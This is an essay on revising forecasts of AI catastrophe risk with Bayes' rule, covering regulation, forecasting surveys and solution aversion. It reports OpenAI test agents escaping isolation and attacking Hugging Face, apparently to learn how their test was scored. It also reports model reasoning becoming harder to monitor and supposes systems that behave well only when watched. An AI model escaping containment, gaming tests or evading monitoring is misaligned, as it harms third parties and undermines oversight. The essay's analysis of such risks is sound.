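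The European Union has already passed its AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models and requires the makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, including with fines. This shows that the law exists and can be enforced, but it doesn't show that enforcement reduces the risk. Miriam would want to see evidence of that, for example a company that changed or withheld a dangerous model because the Commission told it to. A large fine for late paperwork would show that the Commission is willing to act, but not that it can recognise a dangerous model.

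The Act isn't one of the controls in Miriam's example either, because it doesn't limit how capable a model can be and no agreement extends it to the United States or China. It may still make such controls more likely if it works, or less likely if companies and voters come to see it as a burden.

The United States has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce the accord, so Miriam shouldn't count it as the law in her second figure.

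The accord could still affect her other figures. If the auditors are competent and the companies listen to them, a world without binding controls is a little safer, and she should lower her 20%. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. It can also rewrite its own rules quickly. Anthropic, for example, had published three further versions of its policy by the end of May.

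The accord's effect on the chance of a law is less clear. Politicians may say that the problem is solved and no law is needed. But GovAI noted that voluntary company policies of the kind Anthropic pioneered later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Until there is some sign of which is happening, Miriam should leave the 80% unchanged.

### How well safety techniques work

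A better technique for making AI safe can help whether or not governments adopt controls. Suppose Miriam hears of one that would halve the chance of catastrophe in both cases, from 5% to 2.5% with controls and from 20% to 10% without. Her risk falls to 1.5% with controls and 6% without them, and her overall estimate falls to 4.2%. The policy effect also halves, from 9 points to 4.5, because the controls still remove three quarters of the risk but the risk without them is half as large.

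Halving both figures assumes that companies would use the technique without being forced to. If it were slow or expensive, they might use it widely only under controls. Miriam might then cut her estimate with controls from 5% to 2.5%, but her estimate without them only from 20% to 15%, which would make her policy effect 12.5 points. This is one reason to ask how slow or expensive a technique is, as well as whether it works.

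The safety findings of 2026 were mixed. In August, Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, AI systems that research how to make AI behave as people intend. If systems like these can produce safety methods faster than people can, Miriam should lower both her harm figures. How far she lowers them should depend on whether the methods work on models more capable than the ones these systems studied, and whether people can check the results. An AI system that can do safety research can probably also help build more powerful AI, so the same report may be a reason to raise her 60%.

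OpenAI, by contrast, reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Models of this type write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers check those steps for signs of misbehaviour. If the steps become less informative, developers will miss more of it. Miriam should raise both harm figures, and perhaps the one with controls by a larger proportion, because government inspectors might depend on the same method. If she raises the harm figure with controls from 5% to 10% and the one without them from 20% to 25%, her risk with controls becomes 6%, her risk without them 15%, and her overall estimate 11.4%. The policy effect stays at 9 points, but controls now remove 60% of the risk instead of 75%.

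The bad news from OpenAI could make the good news from Anthropic less valuable, so we can't assume that the two cancel out. People who rely on automated researchers need to be able to tell whether those systems are doing honest work, and one obvious way is to read their reasoning. If that reasoning also becomes harder to monitor, the automated researchers are less useful.

### One event that changes several figures

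In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were being tested on their hacking ability. They were supposed to be isolated, but many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR (2026), a research non-profit, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they had done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

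This is relevant to several of Miriam's figures. The agents were able to break into a real company, which is evidence about capability. They also escaped an environment that should have contained them and pursued something nobody had asked them to, which is evidence about safety techniques. An attack on a real company may also alarm politicians enough to make a law more likely.

Suppose she raises the chance of dangerous capability from 60% to 70%, the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 6% with controls and from 20% to 24% without them, and the chance of a law from 80% to 90%. Her overall estimate becomes 11.1%. It would have been 11.8% if she had left the chance of a law at 80%, so the greater chance of a law offsets part of the increase. Her estimate of the risk without controls rises from 12% to 16.8%, but a critic who sees only that her overall estimate rose by less than three points could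 wrongly accuse her of not taking the incident seriously.

The table collects her revisions. Each row starts from the baseline.

| What Miriam concludes | Figures she changes | Overall | Without controls | With controls | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 8.4% | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Dangerous capability is more likely (ratio of 3) | Capability 60% → 82% | 11.5% | 16.4% | 4.1% | 12.3 points |
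| The same, on weaker evidence (ratio of 1.5) | Capability 60% → 69% | 9.7% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 10.4 points |
| Coordination is much more likely to hold | Coordination 50% → 75% | 6.6% | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Coordination is slightly more likely to hold | Coordination 50% → 55% | 8.0% | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Companies will show less restraint | Harm without controls 20% → 22% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 3% | 10.2 points |
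| A law is less likely to pass | Law 80% → 40% | 10.2% | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Controls work less well | Harm with controls 5% → 12% | 10.1% | 12% | 7.2% | 4.8 points |
| A safety technique halves the harm | Harm 5% → 2.5% and 20% → 10% | 4.2% | 6% | 1.5% | 4.5 points |
| The technique spreads less without controls | Harm 5% → 2.5% and 20% → 15% | 6.0% | 9% | 1.5% | 7.5 points |
| AI is harder to monitor | Harm 5% → 10% and 20% → 25% | 11.4% | 15% | 6% | 9 points |
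| An incident bears on capability, safety and law | Capability 60% → 70%, harm 5% → 6% and 20% → 24%, law 80% → 90% | 11.1% | 16.8% | 4.2% | 12.6 points |

The last row casts doubt on Miriam's assumption that controls are equally likely whether AI proves hard or easy to control. If frightening incidents lead to laws, controls will tend to be adopted where they are needed most, and her 11.1% is somewhat too high.

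### Counting the same evidence twice

One event can justify changing several estimates, but it is easy to mistakenly count it in full toward each one. Suppose Miriam thinks an incident like the one at Hugging Face had a 30% chance of happening if dangerous capability is coming and AI is hard to control. She gives it a 10% chance if the capability is coming and AI is easy to control, and also 10% if the capability isn't coming. She might apply the ratio of 30 to 10 twice, once to raise the chance of dangerous capability from 60% to 82% and again to raise the chance that AI is hard to control.

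The first of those steps is wrong. If she starts by thinking that AI with dangerous capability is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, the incident had an average chance of 20% given that the capability is coming. The correct ratio for the first step is therefore 2, which gives 75%, not 82%. The ratio of 3 is correct for the second step, where she assumes the capability is coming and asks how hard the AI will be to control. That ratio raises the chance that the AI is hard to control from 50% to 75%.

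A more common way to double count is to treat several accounts of one event as several events. OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood, all published reports on the Hugging Face attack, as Fortune (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Going from 60% to 70% on capability implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If Miriam applied that ratio once for each report, she would reach 85%. The second and third reports should change her estimate only to the extent that they contain something new, such as a correction to the first. New articles can also repeat old evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* covered the Zero Energy result in December, but it also described AISI's April test, which readers who had followed the story should already have taken into account.

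Evidence from separate events can overlap too. AISI's April and December results came from different models on different ranges. But once a model had completed The Last Ones in April, it was more likely that some model would solve a harder range later in the year, whether or not dangerous capability is coming by 2100. Say Miriam would give each result a ratio of 3 if she had seen it alone. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9 and takes her from 60% to 93%. But the second ratio should use the probability of the second result *given the first*. If that is 75% when dangerous capability is coming and 50% when it isn't, the second ratio is only 1.5, the combined ratio is 4.5, and she ends at 87%.

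The 23 successful runs on Zero Energy have even more in common. They used one network with one faulty router, and two models from the same company. The repetition is good evidence that these models can reliably solve this range, but much weaker evidence about other networks. Even after another hundred runs with the same fault, Miriam would know no more about how the models would do without it.

### When nothing happens

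People who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes point out that it hasn't caused a catastrophe so far. This is evidence, and by Bayes' rule its strength depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been by now if AI were dangerous.

Suppose Miriam starts out thinking AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. In any one year, she expects a serious incident with 20% probability if it is hard to control and 5% if it is easy. A year with an incident raises her probability that AI is hard to control from 50% to 80%. A year without one lowers it only to 46%, because a quiet year was the most likely outcome either way. Her stronger reaction to an incident isn't a bias towards alarm, because she expects seven quiet years for every year with an incident, and the many small reductions balance the occasional large increase.

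Ten quiet years in a row would lower her estimate to about 15% if each year were an independent test, but they might not be. Years in which AI was too weak to do serious damage provide almost no evidence about what stronger AI would do. A system that behaves well only while people are watching it would also have a clean record until they stopped watching.

Incidents can also go unnoticed or unreported. If Miriam thinks the public hears of only half of them, a year with no reports lowers her 50% to 48% instead of 46%. Even the developer may not know straight away. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

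If there was already an 80% chance of a year with no serious AI incidents, then such a year after a law passes is only slight evidence that the law is working. A regulator's record of the dangerous models it stopped would be more informative.

Finally, a test that nobody has run is different from a test that AI has failed. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre correctly said that the Zero Energy results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. But the range had no security team, so the results also give no evidence that a model couldn't evade one.

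Even a failed test may be only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In April, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

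## Recording forecasts before a result and revising them after it

People can easily find reasons to discount a result once they know it, especially if it is unwelcome. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down in advance how each possible result would change their estimate. Afterwards, they can compare their actual revision with the one they recorded.

Suppose Miriam hears that AISI is about to test new models on a hardened network. She puts the chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2100 at 60%. She thinks a model has a 45% chance of solving the range if dangerous AI is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't, which makes the chance of a solution 33%. Using Bayes' rule, she writes down two revisions:

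- If a model solves the range, her 60% will rise to 82% and her overall estimate from 8.4% to 11.5%.
- If no model solves it, her 60% will fall to 49% and her overall estimate to 6.9%.

She can check these numbers before the result arrives. Her two revised estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, must average out to her present one, and 33% of 82% plus 67% of 49% is 60%. If she had planned to go to 82% after a success and stay at 60% after a failure, the average would be 67%, and she would be counting evidence only when it pointed towards danger. A sceptic who plans to ignore a success but lower their estimate after a failure makes the same mistake in reverse. Anyone who would raise an estimate after one result has to lower it after the opposite result, though not necessarily by as much.

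Breaking the promise doesn't prove bias. The faulty router on Zero Energy was a good reason for Miriam to use a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, and she could hardly have foreseen it. But she should be able to state her reason, and she should ask whether she would have looked for faults in the test as quickly if every model had failed.

### Separate forecasts of the danger and the safeguards

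One such exercise is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026, and if governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

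| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The first safeguard is a set of measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving forbidden help, together with a rule that companies keep their most advanced models proprietary. The second is a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, the two together have a policy effect of 0.85 percentage points.

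These questions separate how large the danger is from how well the remedy works. An expert who thinks screening is useless can answer 1.25% both times without understating the danger. The effect of 0.85 points applies to a world in which AI has already become dangerous, and it would be smaller at the baseline risk of 0.3%.

The experts' numbers also imply that they thought the virology result was unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI passes the test by early 2026, can't give AI more than a 20% chance of passing by then, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. This fits the participants' forecasts, as most didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

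### A condition met years early

After collecting the forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists on the test. The experts had in effect committed to multiplying their risk estimate by five if a model did this.

The promised revision would change the odds from about 3:997 to 15:985, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5. The median expert's answers therefore imply that AI is about five times as likely to pass the test by early 2026 if there is going to be an epidemic in 2028 as if there isn't. The ratio includes the possibility that AI able to pass the test helps someone cause the epidemic.

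The institute's summary reports no second round with the same experts, so it is unknown whether they revised their estimates as they had said they would. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that comes closest to a check. The survey began in August 2025 or later, after o3 had met the condition, and its median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 0.3%. The median should have been about 1.5% if the respondents had shared the earlier experts' views and acted on them.

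The later survey asked 77 people: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It also used a broader definition, which counted any human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, and explicitly included accidents. The change of respondents might explain why the estimate was so low. A group that would have said 0.06% before o3 could have multiplied its estimate by five, as predicted, and arrived at 0.3%. The broader definition can't explain the low estimate, since adding ways for the outcome to happen should raise it.

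Even the original experts might have had good reasons not to revise to 1.5%. When they imagined an AI that could beat virologists at troubleshooting, they may have pictured it being better than o3 at everything else too. AI companies had also started to build classifiers that detect dangerous biological requests, which METR (2026) thought had probably taken months of work. But people who don't want to revise also say that the test turned out to be easier than they thought. A forecaster can make that excuse harder to use by writing down, along with the number they promise to move to, what else they assume about an AI that passes.

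### Novices in a laboratory

Parry and colleagues ran their survey around a randomised trial that tested people instead of AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a relatively safe virus.

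Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict them.

| Median forecast of who would complete the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The result is very strong evidence against the forecast of 27%. If that were the success rate for novices with AI, the chance of four or fewer of the 77 succeeding, as happened, would be about one in a million. The result is much weaker evidence about how much AI helps. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial didn't rule out the multiple that the forecasters expected. Because so few people succeeded in either group,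 the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Active Site's own account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks. For instance, 69% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters had clearly overestimated the novices and had probably overestimated the AI too, though by an uncertain amount.

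Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.67.

That ratio is only a rough guide to how the forecasters weighed the trial. If three people start at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and the last drops to 0.2% while the others don't change, the median falls from 0.3% to 0.2%, although one person used a ratio of about 0.2 and two used a ratio of 1. Rounding also matters with numbers this small, because a fall from 0.26% to 0.24% would be reported as the same drop. The forecasters had also seen three months of other news and one another's predictions. Their estimates ended up closer together, which might be because of the trial or because they saw each other's predictions.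 The ratio of 5 from the earlier study also comes from medians and has the same weaknesses, except for the three months of news.

The 30 people who changed nothing may have had a good reason. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come sooner. A forecaster who believed that before the trial could reasonably ignore its result, but would have had to ignore a success by the AI group too. Anyone who would have raised their estimate if 27% of the AI group had succeeded can't then dismiss the actual result because it involved novices.

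The same goes for the objection that the trial is out of date because it used models from mid-2025 and better ones have appeared since. METR adds that such trials may underestimate what AI can do, because participants take time to learn to use it well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. These are good reasons not to treat the result as proof that AI is harmless. But if the AI group had done well, they would also have been reasons to think the danger was even greater than the trial suggested, so someone who would have cited a success can't use them to dismiss the result entirely.

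Active Site wanted the forecasters to record beforehand how different results would change their views on risk. Parry and colleagues report how views actually changed only for groups. They don't compare each person's promised revision with the actual one, so it isn't clear how many of the 30 had said they wouldn't change their views.

The forecasters also said how they would revise their estimates after a future trial. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. They don't expect either result, since their median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat was a 7% success rate. METR thinks a large effect would now be easier to interpret, because researchers no longer have to argue about how well novices do without AI.

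### Finding questions worth asking

Recording a promise for every possible piece of news would take too long, so forecasters need to know which questions matter most. The value of information is how much the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast. A simple way to calculate it is to multiply the size of the change each answer would cause by the chance of that answer, then add up the results. Here are three questions Miriam might ask, with her overall estimate starting at 8.4%.

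| Question | Chance of yes | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model solve the hardened range? | 33% | 11.5% | 6.9% | 2.0 points |
| Will a law pass? | 80% | 7.5% | 12% | 1.4 points |
| Will a very rare and alarming event happen? | 1% | 50% | 8.0% | 0.8 points |

For the first question, a yes would raise her estimate by 3.1 points and a no would lower it by 1.5. Weighting these changes by their probabilities, 33% and 67%, gives about one point each, so the answer would change her estimate by about two points on average. The alarming event would change her estimate far more than the test would, but it is so unlikely that the average change from asking about it is less than half as large.

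The ranking depends on which estimate she wants to improve. The question about the law is worth 1.4 points for her overall estimate but nothing for her estimates of the risk without controls or the policy effect. If she is deciding whether to support the law, she should look for questions that would change her 5% or her 20%, such as whether inspectors can spot a dangerous model.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each what events would change their estimate, and offered $1,000 for any question that ended up among the most valuable. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction estimate if it happened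 or didn't.

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The most informative interview question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Its answer would be expected to remove 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.14% for a popular question about when machines would match human intelligence.

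The exact scores deserve little trust, because only eight superforecasters rated the questions and they spent no more than a minute on each. They were also sceptical of AI risk, while most of the experts interviewed were worried about it. The superforecasters seemed to prefer questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether AI was aligned with human interests.

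The top question makes it hard to separate risk from policy. A yes would show both that AI is deadly and that governments can't cope, and the forecaster would still have to work out how much each had contributed to the revision. Low scores are also ambiguous. A question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%, but the superforecasters may have been nearly sure of the answer already, or they may have thought restrictions useless.

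Will Aldred raised a related puzzle in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if there was a "warning shot", an alarming incident short of catastrophe, than if there wasn't. Aldred accepted that a warning shot would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but pointed out that it might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. A forecaster can account for both effects by recording two promises. Miriam could write down how a warning shot would change her 12% estimate of the risk without controls, and how it would change her 80% estimate of the chance of a law.

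McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the forecasters again as the questions start to resolve in 2030, to check whether they revise their forecasts as they said they would. This would provide the person-by-person comparison that the biology surveys lack. The institute has also searched for such questions in an adversarial collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk.

### Scoring the forecasts from 2022

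An old forecast can be useful even if nobody made a promise along with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from the institute's 2022 tournament with what happened. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. On three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the domain experts gave them 24.6%.

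For each of the four outcomes, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a ratio between 2.2 and 3.7 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be nearly decisive if the outcomes were independent, but all four depend on the same general improvement in language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong about all four. The correct combined ratio is above 1 but may be closer to 4 than to 65.

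The superforecasters should therefore expect dangerous capability sooner or with more confidence. That change alone can't close the gap between their 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and the experts' 3%. A superforecaster who went from thinking dangerous capability 50% likely to being certain of it would double their estimate. Going from 0.38% to 3% that way would require an initial probability of dangerous capability below 13%. The rest of the disagreement must be about what happens once the capability exists, and results on mathematics tests are weak evidence about that.

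The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and neither did better individually than a formula that assumed nothing would change. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views on long-term risks, so neither camp can use the scores to argue that the better forecasters agree with it about extinction.

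### New evidence or a new definition

A published estimate can change because the forecasters learned something, because the group has different members, or because the question now means something else. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes, the change in a group's forecast might come entirely from a change in who is forecasting. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds.)

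The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids the problem of changing membership for one question by comparing answers from the same people. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked a panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. It repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the people and the question were the same, these changes are revisions of belief. They are small, and 74% of the participants moved by no more than one point in either direction. The question was about the size of AI's effect and not about its danger.

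The same survey also covered AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050, but that is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts thought 80% likely. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median lies between those years. Comparing 2050 with an unconditional date from another survey could therefore suggest a change of mind that never happened.

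One of the panel's forecasts was nearly exceeded before the survey closed. METR rates AI models by the longest software tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. The panel's experts expected the record at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. The experts also thought the record would probably reach eight hours by 2030. Anyone who stood by that date after May ought to explain why progress would slow or why the Mythos result was a fluke.

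The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes revised forecasts every few months and explains the changes. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

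Some of that change came from switching to a new version of METR's task measurements, which is the first reason the project lists. Better measurements can be a good reason to revise a forecast, but getting them isn't the same as learning that AI has improved faster than expected. The project could separate the effects of new measurements and faster progress by running its model on the old and new measurements of the same AI systems, and then adding the newest systems. The modelling assumptions matter at least as much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the project's model because changing a single parameter could move its forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

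The project's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made all forecast dates from then on conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically possible. The forecasters said they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their published notes implied that the dates did, but some forecasters had assumed the opposite.

If a forecaster had been allowing for a slowdown, the new definition changes her overall estimate into one that assumes no government intervention, and so brings her date forward without any new evidence. Suppose she gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if governments don't intervene and a 20% chance if they do, and thinks intervention is 25% likely. Her overall probability is 50%, so her median date is the end of 2029. Under the new definition she would report a 60% probability by then,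 and an earlier median. A reader who follows only the dates would think she had become more worried about AI, when she had only stopped counting the chance of intervention.

The same update added two new ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that both gave about the same date as the original method, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the main inputs for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if several people with no date already in mind had chosen them. The forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, but said they had tried not to look at the results first.

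People can reasonably revise a forecast without new information. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave his dates and then moved them slightly later, mostly because he had thought about them more carefully. A forecaster who records such a revision as a response to evidence may later count that evidence again.

A series of dated forecasts also shows which way people revise. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas almost everyone who revised in 2025 moved it later. Many people moving the same way within a few months needn't be a mistake, because they were reading the same news. It is more suspicious if one person raises the probability of AGI by 2035 at every review for years, because someone who can predict that their next revision will be upwards should make it now.

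## How dislike of a policy changes belief in the problem

Solution aversion is doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy proposed for it. Daniel, who opposes the licensing law, would show it if he gave less weight to a report of a dangerous AI system because the report might help the law pass. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, gave a medical example in a column for the Bangor Daily News. A patient may question a diagnosis and ask for a second opinion if the treatment is a gruelling year long, but may simply accept treatment if it is only a pill.

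Asking for a second opinion is sensible, because the patient would lose a year if the diagnosis were wrong. But it would be a mistake to think the illness less likely because the treatment is unpleasant. Similarly, Daniel can reasonably want stronger evidence before accepting an expensive law than a cheap one, but the expense doesn't make AI any safer.

### Campbell and Kay's four studies

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay asked why American Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. They suspected that many Republicans object less to the idea of warming than to the government regulation usually proposed in response.

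Their first study measured opinions without an experimental manipulation. The blog post *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014) reports that 60% of Republicans agreed with the climate science, compared with 81% of Democrats, and that Republicans expected climate policies to do more harm to the economy. People who expected more economic harm tended to be more sceptical about climate change. This fits solution aversion, but it also fits the reverse explanation, that people who already think the problem is imaginary see any spending on it as a waste.

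In the second study, an experiment, all participants read that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, expected temperatures to rise by 3.2°F (1.8°C) this century and said that humans were responsible. Some read this alongside a proposal to restrict emissions, and others alongside a proposal for the United States to profit from leading the world in green technology. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the science when the proposal was about green technology and 22% when it was about restricting emissions. The choice of proposal made no difference to whether Democrats agreed with the science.

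Sunstein gave different figures for this experiment, 64% and 17%. The 55% and 22% come from a sentence in the paper, quoted in the blog post. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, they are the shares of Republicans who expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement predicted. Sunstein described his figures as agreement with the IPCC, so they probably come from a separate question about the panel's statement. The gap is large on either measure, at 33 points in the paper's figures and 47 in Sunstein's.

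The temperature question has a weakness that matters for research on AI. How far temperatures rise depends partly on what governments do, and the question doesn't hold policy fixed, so a reader who has just seen a proposal to limit emissions could sensibly expect a little less warming. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because Democrats presumably had at least as much faith in regulation and didn't lower their answers.

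The experiments were also small. Duke Today reported samples of 120 to 188 people, only some of whom were Republicans. If 30 Republicans had read each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from about 10 points to about 56. The effect would probably be real, but it could be anywhere from modest to very large.

In their third study, Campbell and Kay gave a group of Republicans a warning from the American Lung Association about air pollution. Those who believed strongly in free markets were more likely to accept the warning when the proposed remedy was market-friendly than when it was government regulation.

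The fourth study tested for the effect among people with liberal views, using violent break-ins as the problem. Supporters of gun control thought the violence was more serious when the proposed solution was tighter gun laws than when it was looser ones. Supporters of gun rights leaned the other way, though Campbell and Kay claimed only a difference in direction.

Comparing two remedies can't show whether supporters of gun control played the violence down when they disliked the remedy or played it up when they liked it. The climate experiment gives a hint that dislike had the larger effect. In the first study, 60% of Republicans agreed with the science, which is much closer to the 55% who agreed when the remedy was green technology than to the 22% who agreed when it was regulation. But the first study used different people and may have asked them a different question.

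### Later experiments on COVID-19 and immigration

*Not My Pandemic* (2021) reports an experiment on COVID-19 with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the material emphasised government regulation. Liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when it emphasised market-oriented remedies. Strictly speaking, only the conservatives showed solution aversion, because authorising a vaccine is a policy, and people can oppose it without doubting that the disease is dangerous.

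In *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*, Brookfield (2016) told students that 63% of injured undocumented workers had received little or no care, and that 40% of undocumented workers had suffered wage theft. The students then read either a lenient or a strict proposal for legalising undocumented immigrants, and gave their own estimates of both percentages. Among economically conservative students, those who read the lenient proposal put the share of injured workers without proper care about 13 percentage points lower than those who read the strict one. The choice of proposal made no detectable difference to their estimates of wage theft.

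These results are based on only 50 students. Brookfield measured their politics on three scales and used the economic one, because on the general scale the group was too liberal to allow a fair comparison. That choice is reasonable, but the more scales and outcomes a researcher can choose from, the more likely one combination is to show an effect by chance.

In his second study, of 243 people recruited online, conservatives who disliked the policy they had read gave lower estimates of both kinds of harm. But he couldn't assign dislike at random, and the low estimates may have caused the dislike, since people who think a harm is rare have less reason to support a policy against it.

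Neither project repeated Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. Repeating it directly with a large sample would give a better estimate of the effect's size than another small study on a new subject.

Heterodox Academy's *What ‘civic dialogue’ programs leave out* describes research in which ideology explained Americans' views of the pandemic better than their direct experience of it did. Conservatives may have played down the disease because a serious threat would justify restrictions they disliked, and liberals may have exaggerated it because they favoured those restrictions. The researchers couldn't tell which happened more.

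### One feeling about both risk and benefit

Someone may dislike AI regulation because they like AI. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging both the risk and the benefit of something from a single feeling about it, so liking something makes it seem useful and safe, and disliking it has the opposite effect.

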